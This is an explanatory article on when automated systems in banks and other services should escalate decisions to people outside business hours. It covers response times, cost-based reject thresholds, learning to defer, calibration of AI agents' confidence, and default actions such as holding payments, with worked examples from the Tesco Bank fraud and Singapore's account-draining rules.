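# Human escalation thresholds and response times for automated decisions outside business hours

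## What does escalation outside business hours involve?

Banks, exchanges, hospitals and factories use software to make and carry out decisions without a person approving each one. Most of these automated decisions need no human attention. When a case is too large, too risky or too uncertain for the software to decide alone, the software escalates it by passing the case, or an alarm about it, to a person with authority to decide. The escalation threshold is the level of risk, value or uncertainty at which the software must escalate.

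Escalation is fairly easy during the working day, when the person who needs to respond is a few desks away. It is harder out of hours, which means any time the system operates but the staff who normally oversee it are not at work, including nights, weekends and public holidays. Anyone responsible for such a system has to work out when the software should escalate, how quickly a person should respond, and how an investigator should judge the result if something goes wrong.

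### System hours and staff hours

An office that works nine to five, Monday to Friday, is staffed for 40 of the 168 hours in a week. A payment system that never closes therefore operates outside business hours for the other 128, about three quarters of the time. Over an ordinary weekend, the office is unstaffed for 64 hours, from 17:00 on Friday to 09:00 on Monday.

Financial systems are running for longer hours. *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*, from Austria's central bank (OeNB), describes a service that moves euros between accounts within seconds at any hour, all year round, whereas an ordinary transfer can take up to one business day. Banks have had to send and receive these payments since October 2025. The time limit is ten seconds (European Parliament, *Ensuring euro money transfers arrive within ten seconds*). US share trading is also moving towards near-continuous hours, and a legal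 commentary on Mondaq (2026) notes that a trading platform can stay open while the banks, clearing processes and human teams behind it keep more traditional hours.

### One transfer at 02:00 on a Sunday

Suppose that at 02:00 on a Sunday, a customer's account sends €40,000 to a payee it has never paid before. The bank's fraud software scores every transfer for risk, and this one scores above the escalation threshold. The software alerts the on-call fraud analyst, who is off site but must respond within a stated time. The analyst wakes up and presses a button on the phone to acknowledge the alert, which confirms that a person has seen it and taken charge of it. The analyst then logs in, reads the account's history, and calls the customer, who doesn't answer. At 02:40, the analyst cancels the transfer.

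The default action is what the system does if no person answers in time. This bank's default is a hold, which suspends the transaction until a reviewer or the customer confirms it. A different bank might release the money after an hour without an answer. That would suit a customer who is buying a car, but it could cost a customer the money if a thief has taken over the account. With an instant transfer, the software has to act before any person is involved, because nobody can wake up, log in and read an account history in ten seconds.

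The response time here is 40 minutes, measured from the event that needed attention to the human action that dealt with it. Process engineers split such intervals into steps. *Human Factors*, by the offshore safety body Step Change in Safety, lists detection, diagnosis, planning and action, and compares the time they take with the time available. A slightly longer list is more useful outside business hours: detection, alert, acknowledgement, understanding, decision and action. The extra steps matter because software can detect a problem many hours before anyone with authority knows about it.

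### Where the time goes

An attack on Tesco Bank, the banking arm of a British supermarket, shows how badly each step can be delayed at a weekend. In November 2016 attackers made thousands of fraudulent debit card payments from accounts at the bank. The *Final Notice* (2018), in which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank £16.4 million, records that the attack began at 02:00 on Saturday and that an effective block came into force at 03:35 on Monday. The response time was 49 hours and 35 minutes, and the attackers netted £2.26 million.

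Detection, the time until software or a person notices the event, took two hours. At 04:00 the bank's fraud software began texting customers, asking them to call about their accounts. Detection tends to be slower at night because fewer people, including customers who would report a strange payment, are awake to catch what the software misses.

Most of Saturday's delay came at the alert step. The fraud software had no setting to warn the analysts that it was texting customers in large numbers, so the bank's staff learned of the trouble from customers who rang in. At 08:25 they emailed the specialist fraud strategy team's inbox, which nobody read at weekends. The written procedure was to telephone the analyst on call. They sent two more emails that afternoon. At 21:30 the out-of-hours team tried to open an incident at the highest level, but the service desk declined because the problem was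 not an IT matter. It did contact an incident manager, but the weekend rota had the wrong telephone number for the next manager in the chain. The analyst finally got a call at 23:00, 21 hours after the first fraudulent payment. Much of this is peculiar to Tesco Bank, but the inbox problem probably isn't. Messages sent to a channel that works well on weekdays can go unread on a Saturday without the sender knowing.

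A rule requiring acknowledgement would have exposed the problem early. At 14:29 on Saturday, a colleague in customer services asked about the volume of calls and was told that the on-call analyst was dealing with it, but the analyst didn't learn of the problem for another eight and a half hours. If a team expects explicit confirmation within, say, ten minutes, silence is a reason to try somebody else. Silence is also more likely out of hours, since the person may be asleep, driving or out of signal.

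Sleep matters most when people are trying to understand what is going on, which engineers call diagnosis. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on the impairment people experience just after waking. It affects decision-making, problem-solving and reaction time, and studies disagree about how long it lasts, with estimates from minutes to two hours. *Exercising Caution Upon Waking* puts the typical figure at 15 to 30 minutes, and longer for people who wake during the night. An analyst who is woken by an alert and acknowledges it two minutes later may therefore not be able to judge it for some time.

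By 01:45 on Sunday, less than three hours after the phone call, Tesco Bank's analysts had traced most of the payments to Brazil and written a rule to block them. But they had entered the currency code for the euro instead of the country code for Brazil. Nobody was checking whether the rule worked, and the team only learned that it had failed when it met at 07:00. The Financial Conduct Authority does not attribute the error to tiredness, and people make typing errors during the day too. The case does fit a pattern from industry, however. *Plug Holes in Swiss Cheese Model*, a 2017 article in a chemical engineering magazine, cites a study of 11 incidents in which vessels overflowed. It reports that operators had mostly failed to notice the problem or had mistaken its cause, and much less often knew what to do and then did the wrong thing. The sample is small and comes from a different industry.

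The analyst who understands the problem at night may lack the authority to take drastic action, and whoever has that authority may be asleep. Tesco Bank's senior managers heard about the attack at 15:00 on Sunday, 37 hours after it began. At 23:30 they decided to stop all online and contactless debit card payments. They decided this before anyone fully understood the problem, as outside experts didn't find the last fault in the fraud system's set-up until 00:59 on Monday. A wide enough block doesn't require a complete diagnosis. If someone with the authority to impose such a block had been on the phone at nine on Saturday morning, the fraud might well have ended that day, though the block would have stopped honest customers' payments too.

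Action, the time from the decision until it takes effect, was another four hours and five minutes. This step takes longer at night if someone other than the decision-maker has to change the system, because that person must first be woken, briefed and connected.

### Who covers the night

Cover means that one person or team takes over another's monitoring duty. Outside business hours, organisations usually provide it through staff on site, staff on call, or a team in another time zone.

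When staff on site are awake and at their screens, the alert and the acknowledgement take seconds. This arrangement is normal in hospitals and large control rooms, but it is expensive, and people sometimes leave their desks. In a staffing test from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, HSE (2001), the assessor first asks whether the control room always has someone in it. If the operator goes out into the plant, the assessor asks for the longest time they are away, and whether that is more than the shortest time in which a fault could become unrecoverable. The same comparison would work for a bank's fraud desk, using the shortest time in which stolen money could become unrecoverable.

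Staff on call cost less and respond more slowly. Google's *Being On-Call*, a guide to how the company's engineers look after its services, gives typical agreed response times of 5 minutes for systems that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. These times depend on how much downtime the business will tolerate. A service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter, and the engineer must respond, find the fault and repair it within that time. Many teams at Google also name a secondary engineer, who in some teams picks up any alert that the primary misses.

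A stated response time of 5 minutes covers only the early steps of escalation and gives little indication of what the person can do next. The Mondaq commentary argues that, in overnight trading, designating someone as on call is not enough if they lack system access, technical support or the authority to act. Similarly, an analyst who can see a suspicious transfer but has no permission to cancel it from home adds a step to the escalation chain and can do little to stop the transfer.

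The third arrangement, which engineers call "follow the sun", hands the work to colleagues for whom it is daytime. Google prefers it for services with enough work to justify two sites, partly because night shifts damage people's health, although it requires some extra communication and coordination. The weak point is the handover. In a case against Citigroup's London trading arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a monitoring team that went on scheduled leave and handed over as planned to another team in the same firm. The covering team failed to react to 284 alerts about oversized orders.

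### What the person is there to do

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EU institutions' data protection authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives a working definition of human oversight. At least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. People can be involved at different stages, from the design of a system to audits of its past decisions, according to the same paper. For out-of-hours work, the useful distinction is between approval before an action, monitoring with the power to stop it, and review afterwards.

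Response time matters when a person approves or monitors automated decisions, but hardly at all when a person reviews them afterwards. Under approval, the system cannot act until a person agrees. Gerlach (2026), in *Human in the loop*, uses the title phrase for this arrangement and recommends it for high-risk tasks such as medical diagnoses and financial approvals. If the response is slow, the customer's €40,000 is not transferred until somebody looks at it. Under monitoring, which Gerlach calls "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. If the system goes wrong, a slow response lets the damage continue. Under review, an auditor who examines Sunday's transfers on Wednesday can find errors, arrange refunds and get the threshold changed, but starting two hours earlier would not stop transfers that have already gone through.

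The default action can change oversight from approval to monitoring, and staff may not notice. For example, a bank's analysts might have to approve every large transfer on weekdays. At weekends, the bank uses the same software and alerts but releases any transfer that nobody has responded to within an hour. The analysts still officially approve large transfers, but from Friday evening to Monday morning they only monitor them and have an hour to object.

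Either form also needs more than speed to work. The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, lists four conditions for effective oversight: the means to intervene, the information needed to evaluate a decision, the authority to override it, and intentions that fit the role.

### Blocks and kill switches

Some controls, such as hard blocks, work without anyone awake to operate them. A hard block is a limit that stops an action and that the person making the request cannot override. For example, a payment system could refuse every transfer above €100,000 at night. Tesco Bank's final measure on the Monday morning was a hard block from the customer's side. It also prevented honest customers from paying online or by contactless card for more than thirteen hours, until 17:10 that day.

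A soft block is a warning that the person making the request can override, such as a box on a trader's screen warning that an order is ten times the usual size, with a button to continue. The Prudential Regulation Authority also distinguishes soft blocks from hard blocks, which can't be overridden, and found that Citigroup's traders could easily click through their soft blocks. When software makes a request at night, nobody is at the screen to read the warning, so the designers have to decide beforehand whether it stops the action or does nothing.

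A kill switch immediately stops an automated system or cancels its outstanding orders. In the UK, *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires investment firms to have one that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they are connected to. If a trading program starts sending faulty orders at 03:00, a person with access to the switch can withdraw every order still waiting in the market. The switch cannot reverse completed trades, so the losses it prevents depend on how quickly that person reaches it.

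## When should a system hand a decision to a person?

The standard answer comes from pattern recognition, the study of machines that sort images, signals or records into classes. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow considered machines that can leave an uncertain case unclassified. A person then has to review the case, but a mistake is usually worse. Under Chow's rule, the machine leaves a case unclassified whenever the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the loss from having a person review it.

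*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the rule for two classes, with a mistake costing 1 and a refusal costing 0.2. Under this rule, software that screens payments for fraud would block a payment when the chance of fraud is above 80%, release it when the chance is below 20%, and pass everything in between to a person. It would block a payment at either 88% or 96%, so its estimates need to be accurate mainly around the two cut-offs.

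Working in money is often easier. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which concerns AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks), derives the rule from a labour cost for each review and a larger cost for each error. The agent should escalate when its confidence falls below 1 − (labour cost ÷ error cost). If a review costs £15 and an error costs £2,000, the agent should escalate unless it is at least 99.25% sure. If it acted when only 90% sure, its errors would cost £200 per case on average, compared with £15 for a review.

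Out of hours, the cost of a refusal depends on the time. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a refusal cost that can differ from case to case, so the rule can account for this. Applying it still requires an estimate of the refusal cost at a given hour, such as 03:00.

### Adding the cost of waiting

Suppose a bank's software can either release a transfer or hold it for an analyst. Let p be the chance that releasing it is wrong, and L the loss if it is. A review costs c in staff time, waiting costs d per minute, and the wait lasts t minutes. The analyst misses a share e of the errors.

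If the software goes ahead, the expected cost is p × L. If it escalates, the bank pays c + d × t and still loses p × e × L on average, from the errors the analyst misses. As long as analysts never overturn a correct decision, escalation is cheaper when:

p > (c + d × t) / (L × (1 − e))

The table applies this to three invented sets of figures.

| | Review (c) | Waiting, per minute (d) | Wait (t) | Loss (L) | Errors missed (e) | Escalate above |
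|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | £5 | £2 | 5 min | £2,000 | 20% | 0.94% |
| Night | £25 | £2 | 30 min | £2,000 | 20% | 5.3% |
| Night, error unnoticed until morning | £25 | £2 | 30 min | £12,000 | 20% | 0.89% |

During the day, the bank should escalate any transfer with more than about a 1% chance of error. At night the review costs more and the analyst takes longer to respond, so the threshold rises to 5.3%, and a transfer with a 3% chance of error goes through unreviewed. But a thief who gets into an account at 02:00 may have until morning to empty it. If that raises the loss to £12,000, the threshold falls to 0.89%, slightly lower than during the day.

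The right night threshold can therefore be higher or lower than the day one. In this example, escalating costs £85 at night, 5.7 times the £15 it costs by day. The night threshold should be lower only if the loss grows by a larger factor, to more than about £11,300. A bank that raises all its thresholds at night so its analysts can sleep is assuming that errors don't get much worse before morning, which is probably true of a duplicate refund but probably not of a stolen password.

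Most of the £85 is the cost of waiting. If nobody could review the transfer between 17:00 on Friday and 09:00 on Monday, the wait would cost £7,680. That is more than the loss the review might prevent, so holding the transfer would make no sense however suspicious it looked. Real waiting costs don't rise by a steady £2 a minute, though. A customer buying a house may lose nothing if the money arrives by noon, but lose the house if it arrives later.

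Waiting can also make the review less useful. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where AI agents handled chats and human workers could take over. Once a customer's mood had deteriorated, human help was much less effective at restoring the service. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative, before the algorithm escalated the chat, could resolve the problem and partly repair the mood. Customer chats are very different from fraud cases, but the formula can represent the effect as a rise in e. If a long wait raises the share of errors that the analyst can no longer correct from 20% to 60%, the second threshold in the table rises from 5.3% to 10.6%. Escalating earlier is usually better than raising the threshold.

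### What the formula assumes about the reviewer

Reviewers sometimes overturn correct decisions. If analysts wrongly block 2% of honest transfers, and each wrong block costs £200, the day threshold rises from 0.94% to 1.18%. This change is small, but it grows quickly as the cost of a wrong block rises.

Modelling the reviewer differently changes the threshold much more. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a junior AI agent that can pass a task to a more capable senior one, which redoes the whole task and succeeds with probability q. Once the junior has no steps left, it should escalate if its own chance of success is below q minus the escalation cost divided by the loss from a failure. Suppose the senior succeeds 95% of the time, and that escalation costs £15 and a failure £2,000, as before. The junior should then escalate only when its chance of being wrong is above 5.75%, about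 six times the day threshold in the table.

The gap arises because a reviewer who checks the software's answer can only remove errors, at least in the simple formula, while one who starts afresh has a 5% chance of getting each case wrong. Human analysts are somewhere in between, because they see the software's alert but also form their own view of the account, which may be worse if they have just woken up. The two answers are so far apart that it would be worth finding out which description fits better before choosing a threshold.

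Some organisations cannot put a price on an error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative in which the operator sets a maximum error rate for the cases the software decides, and the software decides as many cases as it can within that limit. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) instead caps the share of cases sent to people at what they can process. If an on-call analyst can review six transfers an hour and the bank handles 600, the software passes on the riskiest 1%. This keeps the workload steady, but if an attack produces 60 dangerous transfers in an hour, the analyst will still see only six.

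### Learning to defer

The thresholds described so far depend on how uncertain the software is and don't account for reviewers being better at some cases than others. Learning to defer trains a model to either decide a case or pass it to a person, using records of past cases that include both the correct answer and a human expert's answer. The trained system combines a classifier, which produces an answer, with a rejector, which determines whether to use that answer or pass the case on.

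*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the ideal rejector, the rule that decides whether software should pass a case to an expert. It passes the case on if the expert is at least as likely as the software to be right. For example, software with a 70% chance of being right should keep a case if experts get that kind of case right 60% of the time, but software with a 90% chance should pass a case on if experts would get it right 97% of the time.

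Taken literally, this rule would send every case to the best analyst. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adapts it for teams with limited capacity. One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent, and another estimates the chance that each analyst would judge it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to maximize the expected number of correct decisions, weighted by cost, without exceeding anyone's limit. The operator supplies the limits when the system runs, so they can differ between Tuesday afternoon and Sunday night without retraining.

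The researchers, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested the method on a public dataset of one million synthetic applications to open a bank account, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. They trained a model on the first three months of data to flag suspicious applications, which nine simulated analysts then reviewed. The analysts' error rates depended on the details of each application. The training data contained only one analyst's decision per case, as a real bank's records might. The six scenarios combined two alert rates with three ratios between the cost of rejecting an honest applicant and the cost of accepting a fraudulent one. The researchers ran 25 tests per scenario, varying the training data and the analysts' capacities.

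On average, the new method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4%. In one scenario, a missed fraud cost about 17 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer. Counting a missed fraud as 1, errors cost 4.58 per 100 cases when the software decided every flagged case, 4.0 when cases were split randomly between analysts and software, 3.63 with an older learning-to-defer method, and 3.4 with the new one. In another scenario, where a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a wrong rejection, the new method did no better than random assignment, and the models of the analysts couldn't reliably predict which decisions would be correct.

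These results are encouraging for a staffed fraud desk, but they are limited evidence of how the system would perform on the night shift. The analysts were simulated. To measure how well the system chose between people, the test gave the software only about a tenth of the flagged cases, but at 03:00 the software would have to take nearly all of them.

Alves and colleagues also argue that training the classifier and the rejector together, as some methods do, lets the classifier specialise in the cases it will keep and do badly on those it will pass on. This matters more out of hours, because if the analysts are absent, the software has to decide the cases it is worst at. A bank that expects to run without reviewers for part of the week should train the classifier on all cases, even if this makes it somewhat less accurate during the day.

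### Reviewers who are busy or tired

Researchers have since dropped the assumption that an expert is always available and always equally good. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, accounted for the delay that builds up when reviewers have more posts than they can check. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, proved that the best policy sends fewer cases to people as the queue grows, because each new case delays the others.

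Tiredness calls for a similar adjustment. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system that tracks how many cases the reviewer has handled. Its simulated reviewers improve as they warm up, then decline, and only the cases passed to them add to their fatigue. Training therefore favours saving the reviewer for the hard cases. The system was more accurate than earlier methods at the same level of human workload. But the simulation assumes that every reviewer starts a session rested, as if after a night's sleep, which isn't true of an analyst who gets a call at 02:00 after working all day.

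Mou and colleagues tested deferral on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who became less accurate during each working day and recovered less towards the end of the week. They took this pattern from a study of hospital trainees and exaggerated it to make differences between the methods clearer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the software and radiologist together scored 0.792 with ordinary learning to defer and 0.837 with an alternative method.

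A version of the system with a separate deferral rule for each time slot and a version that also tracked the radiologist's recent mistakes did almost equally well. If a person's performance follows a routine, setting a threshold for each time slot may provide most of the benefit, and a bank could do this without monitoring individual analysts. In a separate test on everyday images, recent mistakes became more informative when the expert departed from the usual pattern.

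### Waking someone or leaving a ticket

The software can escalate a case at night without waking anyone by adding a ticket to a work queue for staff to deal with on the next working day.

A single transfer on hold at 02:00 on Sunday has 31 hours to wait until opening time on Monday. Using the figures from the table, waking an analyst costs £25 for the review and £60 for a 30-minute wait, while leaving a ticket costs £5 for the review and £3,720 for the wait. Waking someone is cheaper unless waiting costs less than about one penny a minute. The £20 premium for a night review is perhaps too low, since it leaves out the effect of tiredness on the analyst's work the next day and the chance that the analyst resigns. But even a £500 premium would be worth paying for a customer who urgently needs the money.

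The choice is harder when many small failures add up. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes how the company's engineers handle this for online services. An SLO, or service-level objective, is a target such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the number of failures that the service can afford in that time. Google recommends these starting points:

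- Alert the on-call engineer at once if the service spends 2% of its budget in one hour, or 5% in six hours.
- Open a ticket if it spends 10% in three days.

The numbers make sense for a fault that starts at 17:00 on Friday, when the office will be empty until 09:00 on Monday. At 2% an hour, the fault uses up the whole budget by 19:00 on Sunday. At 5% every six hours, it uses just over half by Monday morning. At 10% every three days, it uses only about 9%, so it can wait. Google adds that some teams may prefer a ticket for the six-hour alert, depending on the workload and on who is on call at weekends and holidays. A team that does this accepts that a fault over one weekend could use half the month's budget or more.

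Google advises against alerting someone only after the error rate has stayed high for a set time, such as an hour. The delay avoids waking people for brief faults, but a complete outage would use up 140% of the month's error budget in that hour. Each recovery also resets the timer, so with a ten-minute delay, a service that failed completely for five minutes in every ten would never trigger an alert. Google prefers to check a long period and a short one together, such as the past hour and the past five minutes. The alert then stops soon after the fault does, which avoids waking people for a problem that has already ended.

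On a quiet night, one failed request can be enough to wake an engineer. If a service receives ten requests an hour, that failure uses 13.9% of its monthly error budget. Google suggests sending artificial requests to provide more evidence, monitoring several small services as a group, having the software retry failed requests, or accepting a lower reliability target.

A bank could apply the same method to wrong decisions. If it can tolerate £30,000 a month in losses from unreviewed transfers, it would wake an analyst when losses reach £600 in an hour or £1,500 in six hours, and leave a ticket when they reach £3,000 in three days. A server registers a failed request immediately, but a bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until a customer complains, so it needs a faster signal, even a rough one. At Tesco Bank, an alert based on the number of texts the fraud software was sending customers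 could have reached the on-call analyst up to 19 hours before the telephone call did.

### What can trigger an escalation

The formula requires the chance of an error and the size of the loss, but operators often know neither very well. In practice, they use simpler triggers, each a proxy for part of the formula.

| Trigger | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | A transfer above €10,000 | Easy to set, explain and audit | Misses small losses that add up |
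| Confidence | An estimated chance of error above 0.94% | Draws on everything the model has learned | Fails if the estimates are wrong |
| Novelty | A payment unlike any in the training data | Works where confidence scores are least reliable | Raises alarms about harmless oddities |
| Irreversibility | An instant transfer to a new payee | Stops actions that nobody can undo in the morning | Takes no account of how likely an error is |
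| Accumulated exposure | €100,000 of unreviewed transfers since 18:00 | Catches many small errors with one cause | Some of the damage comes first |

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), separates two reasons for a model to refuse a case, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous if many similar cases in the training data had different outcomes. For example, some first-time payments to a car dealer are honest and some are not. More data of the same kind won't necessarily help. A case is novel if it is too different from anything in the training data, for example because of a broken sensor, a change in customers' behaviour, or a criminal who has designed the payment so that the model misclassifies it.

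Most common classifiers can detect ambiguity but not novelty, as Hendrickx and colleagues explain. They learn the boundary between classes, but not which regions contained training data. A payment far from the boundary can get a very confident score even if the training data contained nothing like it. Detecting novelty takes a separate filter that measures how close each case is to the training examples. The filter probably matters more at night, because a model trained mainly on weekday payments will have few examples from 03:00 on a public holiday.

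The loss, L, depends partly on whether staff can reverse the action. If they can reverse it the next morning, L is little more than the cost of doing so, and the threshold can be high. Money sent by instant transfer often cannot be recovered. But a trigger based on irreversibility alone would stop every instant transfer, so irreversibility works best as a reason to lower the threshold for the other triggers.

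Accumulated exposure also matters because the formula considers one case at a time. Suppose 1,000 transfers each have a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The expected loss on each is £10, so a £25 review of each one isn't worthwhile. If the errors are independent, the bank can expect to lose about £10,000, which is a normal cost of doing business. If one attacker or one faulty rule is behind all of them, the loss could be £2 million. An analyst who looks at the pattern can deal with all 1,000 in a single £25 review, at less than 3p per transfer. Singapore's payment rules similarly combine value and exposure by requiring banks to act when an account is being drained quickly.

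AI agents working on long tasks often escalate after a fixed number of attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a limit of 20 attempts interrupts a task that needs 50 and comes far too late for one that should have needed five. It suggests escalating when there has been no progress over the last 20% of the attempts allowed. It also proposes confidence thresholds that depend on the stakes, such as 90% for a medical agent and 50% for one that summarises text. The 90% looks low, because by the formula in *Act or Escalate?* it is right only if an error costs ten times as much as a review, and many medical errors cost far more.

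### When confidence scores are wrong

A confidence threshold works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match what happens. About 90% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 90% confidence are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probabilities are wrong, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

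Suppose the fraud software gives a group of transfers a 0.5% chance of being wrong, but the true figure is 5%. The day threshold is 0.94%, so the software releases them all. Each transfer costs the bank £100 on average, whereas reviewing it would have brought the total cost down to £35. Lowering the threshold slightly won't fix this, and nothing in the software's output shows the problem.

AI agents can be wrong by much more than this. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. A rule that escalates only when the estimate is below 50% would let such an agent go ahead with most of the tasks it fails. Agents tended to tell successes from failures better before starting than when reviewing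 finished work, although the difference wasn't always significant. Their estimates were best calibrated when the researchers asked them to look for bugs in the work.

Overconfident scores may still put cases in a useful order. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence exceeded the actual success rate with all three methods it tested, but the scores were still useful for ranking. Operators can recalibrate such scores by grouping past cases by score and replacing each score with its group's actual success rate. A capacity-based rule that sends the riskiest 1% of cases to a person uses only the ranking, so it doesn't require recalibration.

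Recalibration can't fix a confidence score that contains no information about whether an answer is right. Saketos and colleagues had small language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the confidence score. The score was informative on mathematics problems, but on medical exam questions accuracy hardly changed with the score until all 20 answers agreed. Even then, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time.

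The researchers then simulated a system that could pass questions to an expert, and measured its excess cost compared with a policy given the model's true accuracy. On the medical questions, taking the scores at face value led to 20 to 65 times the excess cost of their best learning method. On the mathematics problems, doing so was often a reasonable choice. The same kind of score can therefore be safe to rely on for one task but not another, so an operator has to check it on the task in question.

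### Testing a threshold

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. A tester sorts predictions into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in its band. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a model can score perfectly on this measure and still be worthless. In a dataset where 1.1% of applications are fraudulent, a model that gives every application a 1.1% chance of fraud is perfectly calibrated. With the thresholds calculated earlier, it would escalate every application by day and none at night.

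An average calibration error can also hide larger errors near the threshold. The fraud classifier that Alves and colleagues used had a calibration error of between 1.1% and 4.8%, measured on data weighted by cost, and they considered its estimates reliable. That may be accurate enough for dividing work among analysts, but not for applying a threshold of 0.94%, which is smaller than the average error. Testers should check the cases close to the threshold, and check night and weekend cases separately from the rest.

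To check whether the score is informative, the tester plots an error-reject curve, which shows the error rate among the cases the software keeps against the share it passes on to a person. The curve falls steeply if the software passes on the cases it is most likely to get wrong, and stays flat if its choices are no better than random. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) combines such curves with conformal prediction, which uses past cases to give guarantees about the error rate without assuming a particular statistical distribution. The guarantees hold only if new cases resemble the past ones, so a threshold that worked on weekday data may fail on a bank holiday.

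A tester can also compare when an AI agent escalates with when it should, given the costs of an error and a review. *Act or Escalate?* varies the accuracy of an agent's predictions and finds the level at which it escalates half of its cases. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, that level should be 90%. An agent whose level is 70% is too willing to act, whatever confidence it reports.

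Errors are hardest to find in cases that nobody reviews. If the software releases a transfer without review, the bank may never learn whether that was right, so it may have no evidence that the software is wrong to trust that type of case. Saketos and colleagues deal with this by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the software's accuracy, so the software escalates more cases until enough have been reviewed. A simpler method is to have staff check a random sample of the night's unescalated decisions the next morning. This doesn't require waking anyone, but it is too late to stop those transfers.

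The sample has to be large. If the true error rate is 0.94%, an auditor who checks 1,000 transfers can expect to find about nine errors, but could easily find five or fourteen by chance. Distinguishing an error rate of 0.9% from one of 1.5% takes a few thousand cases, and a bank that handles few transfers at night may need months to collect them.

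## What should the system do while it waits for a person?

Software that has escalated a case has five main options while it waits for a person to answer, and many systems combine them.

| Default action | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Carries out its decision and leaves a record for the morning | A small refund that the bank can reclaim |
| Proceed within a limit | Acts up to a fixed amount, then waits | A run of payments from one account |
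| Hold | Suspends the action until someone confirms it | A large transfer to a new payee |
| Refuse | Cancels the request, so the customer has to start again | A transfer to an account that police have linked to fraud |
| Stop safely | Moves to a state in which waiting does little harm | A car whose driver doesn't respond |

Stopping safely matters most when the system controls a machine, because a car that stops in the fast lane can cause a crash, whereas a payment can wait in a queue.

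### Is delay or action harder to undo?

Holding is the better default for a possibly fraudulent €40,000 bank transfer at 02:00. If the money goes to a thief, it can pass through several accounts by morning, whereas an honest customer whose transfer is delayed still has the money and can usually send it later. For a €15 refund that might be a duplicate, the software should proceed, because the amount is small and the bank can recover it later.

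What the system should do can change while it waits, for example when a house buyer's money has to arrive by noon. The software could ask for the customer's deadline when it holds a payment, and put the most urgent cases at the top of the analyst's queue.

Sometimes acting and waiting can both cause harm that is hard to undo. Suppose a company's payroll is due at 06:00 and three of its 300 employees have new account numbers, which could indicate fraud. Holding the whole payroll would leave everyone unpaid, and sending it could give three salaries to a thief. The software can hold those three payments and pay the other 297 people.

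Refusing a payment can be riskier than holding it. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) reports firms' concern that victims who have come to trust a fraudster may send a refused payment through another provider. A hold gives staff time to talk the customer out of paying.

### Singapore's draining test

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, determines who bears the loss in certain phishing scams, where a thief poses as a business or government body and tricks a customer into entering login details on a fake website. *Monetary Authority Of Singapore And Infocomm Media Development Authority Of Singapore Announce* (2024) explains that the financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, added a duty of real-time fraud surveillance after a public consultation. It gave banks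 a further six months to comply because this duty was not in the original proposals.

According to Goh and Tok in *Singapore to implement shared responsibility framework for phishing scams*, the duty applies when an account holds at least S$50,000 immediately before the unauthorised transaction and loses more than half of that balance within 24 hours.

Suppose a thief gets into an account at 01:00 on Sunday, when it holds S$80,000. The thief sends S$20,000 and then S$18,000, which together make up 47.5% of the balance, so neither transfer triggers the test. A third transfer, of S$12,000, would bring the total to 62.5%, so the bank has to stop it and any later transfers to the thief, which leaves S$42,000 in the account. The system therefore allows transfers up to a limit, then holds or blocks them.

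Tham (2024), in *Financial institutions, telcos to be accountable to scam victims*, describes the rule as covering suspicious transactions of more than S$25,000. That figure appears to be half of the smallest balance the test covers, rather than a separate limit. An account holding S$200,000 meets the test only if more than S$100,000 leaves it.

The test is simple to automate, but it has gaps. It doesn't cover an account with S$49,000, because the minimum is S$50,000. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) says a lower minimum could produce too many false alerts, and that banks monitor smaller accounts in other ways. Banks also apply the test to each account separately, so it doesn't cover a customer with S$40,000 in each of three accounts.

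### Block until confirmed, or hold for a day

Once the test is met, the bank can either block the transactions until it obtains further verification, or notify the account holder and block or hold the transactions for at least 24 hours, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS and IMDA Set Out Duties and Liability of Financial Institutions*.

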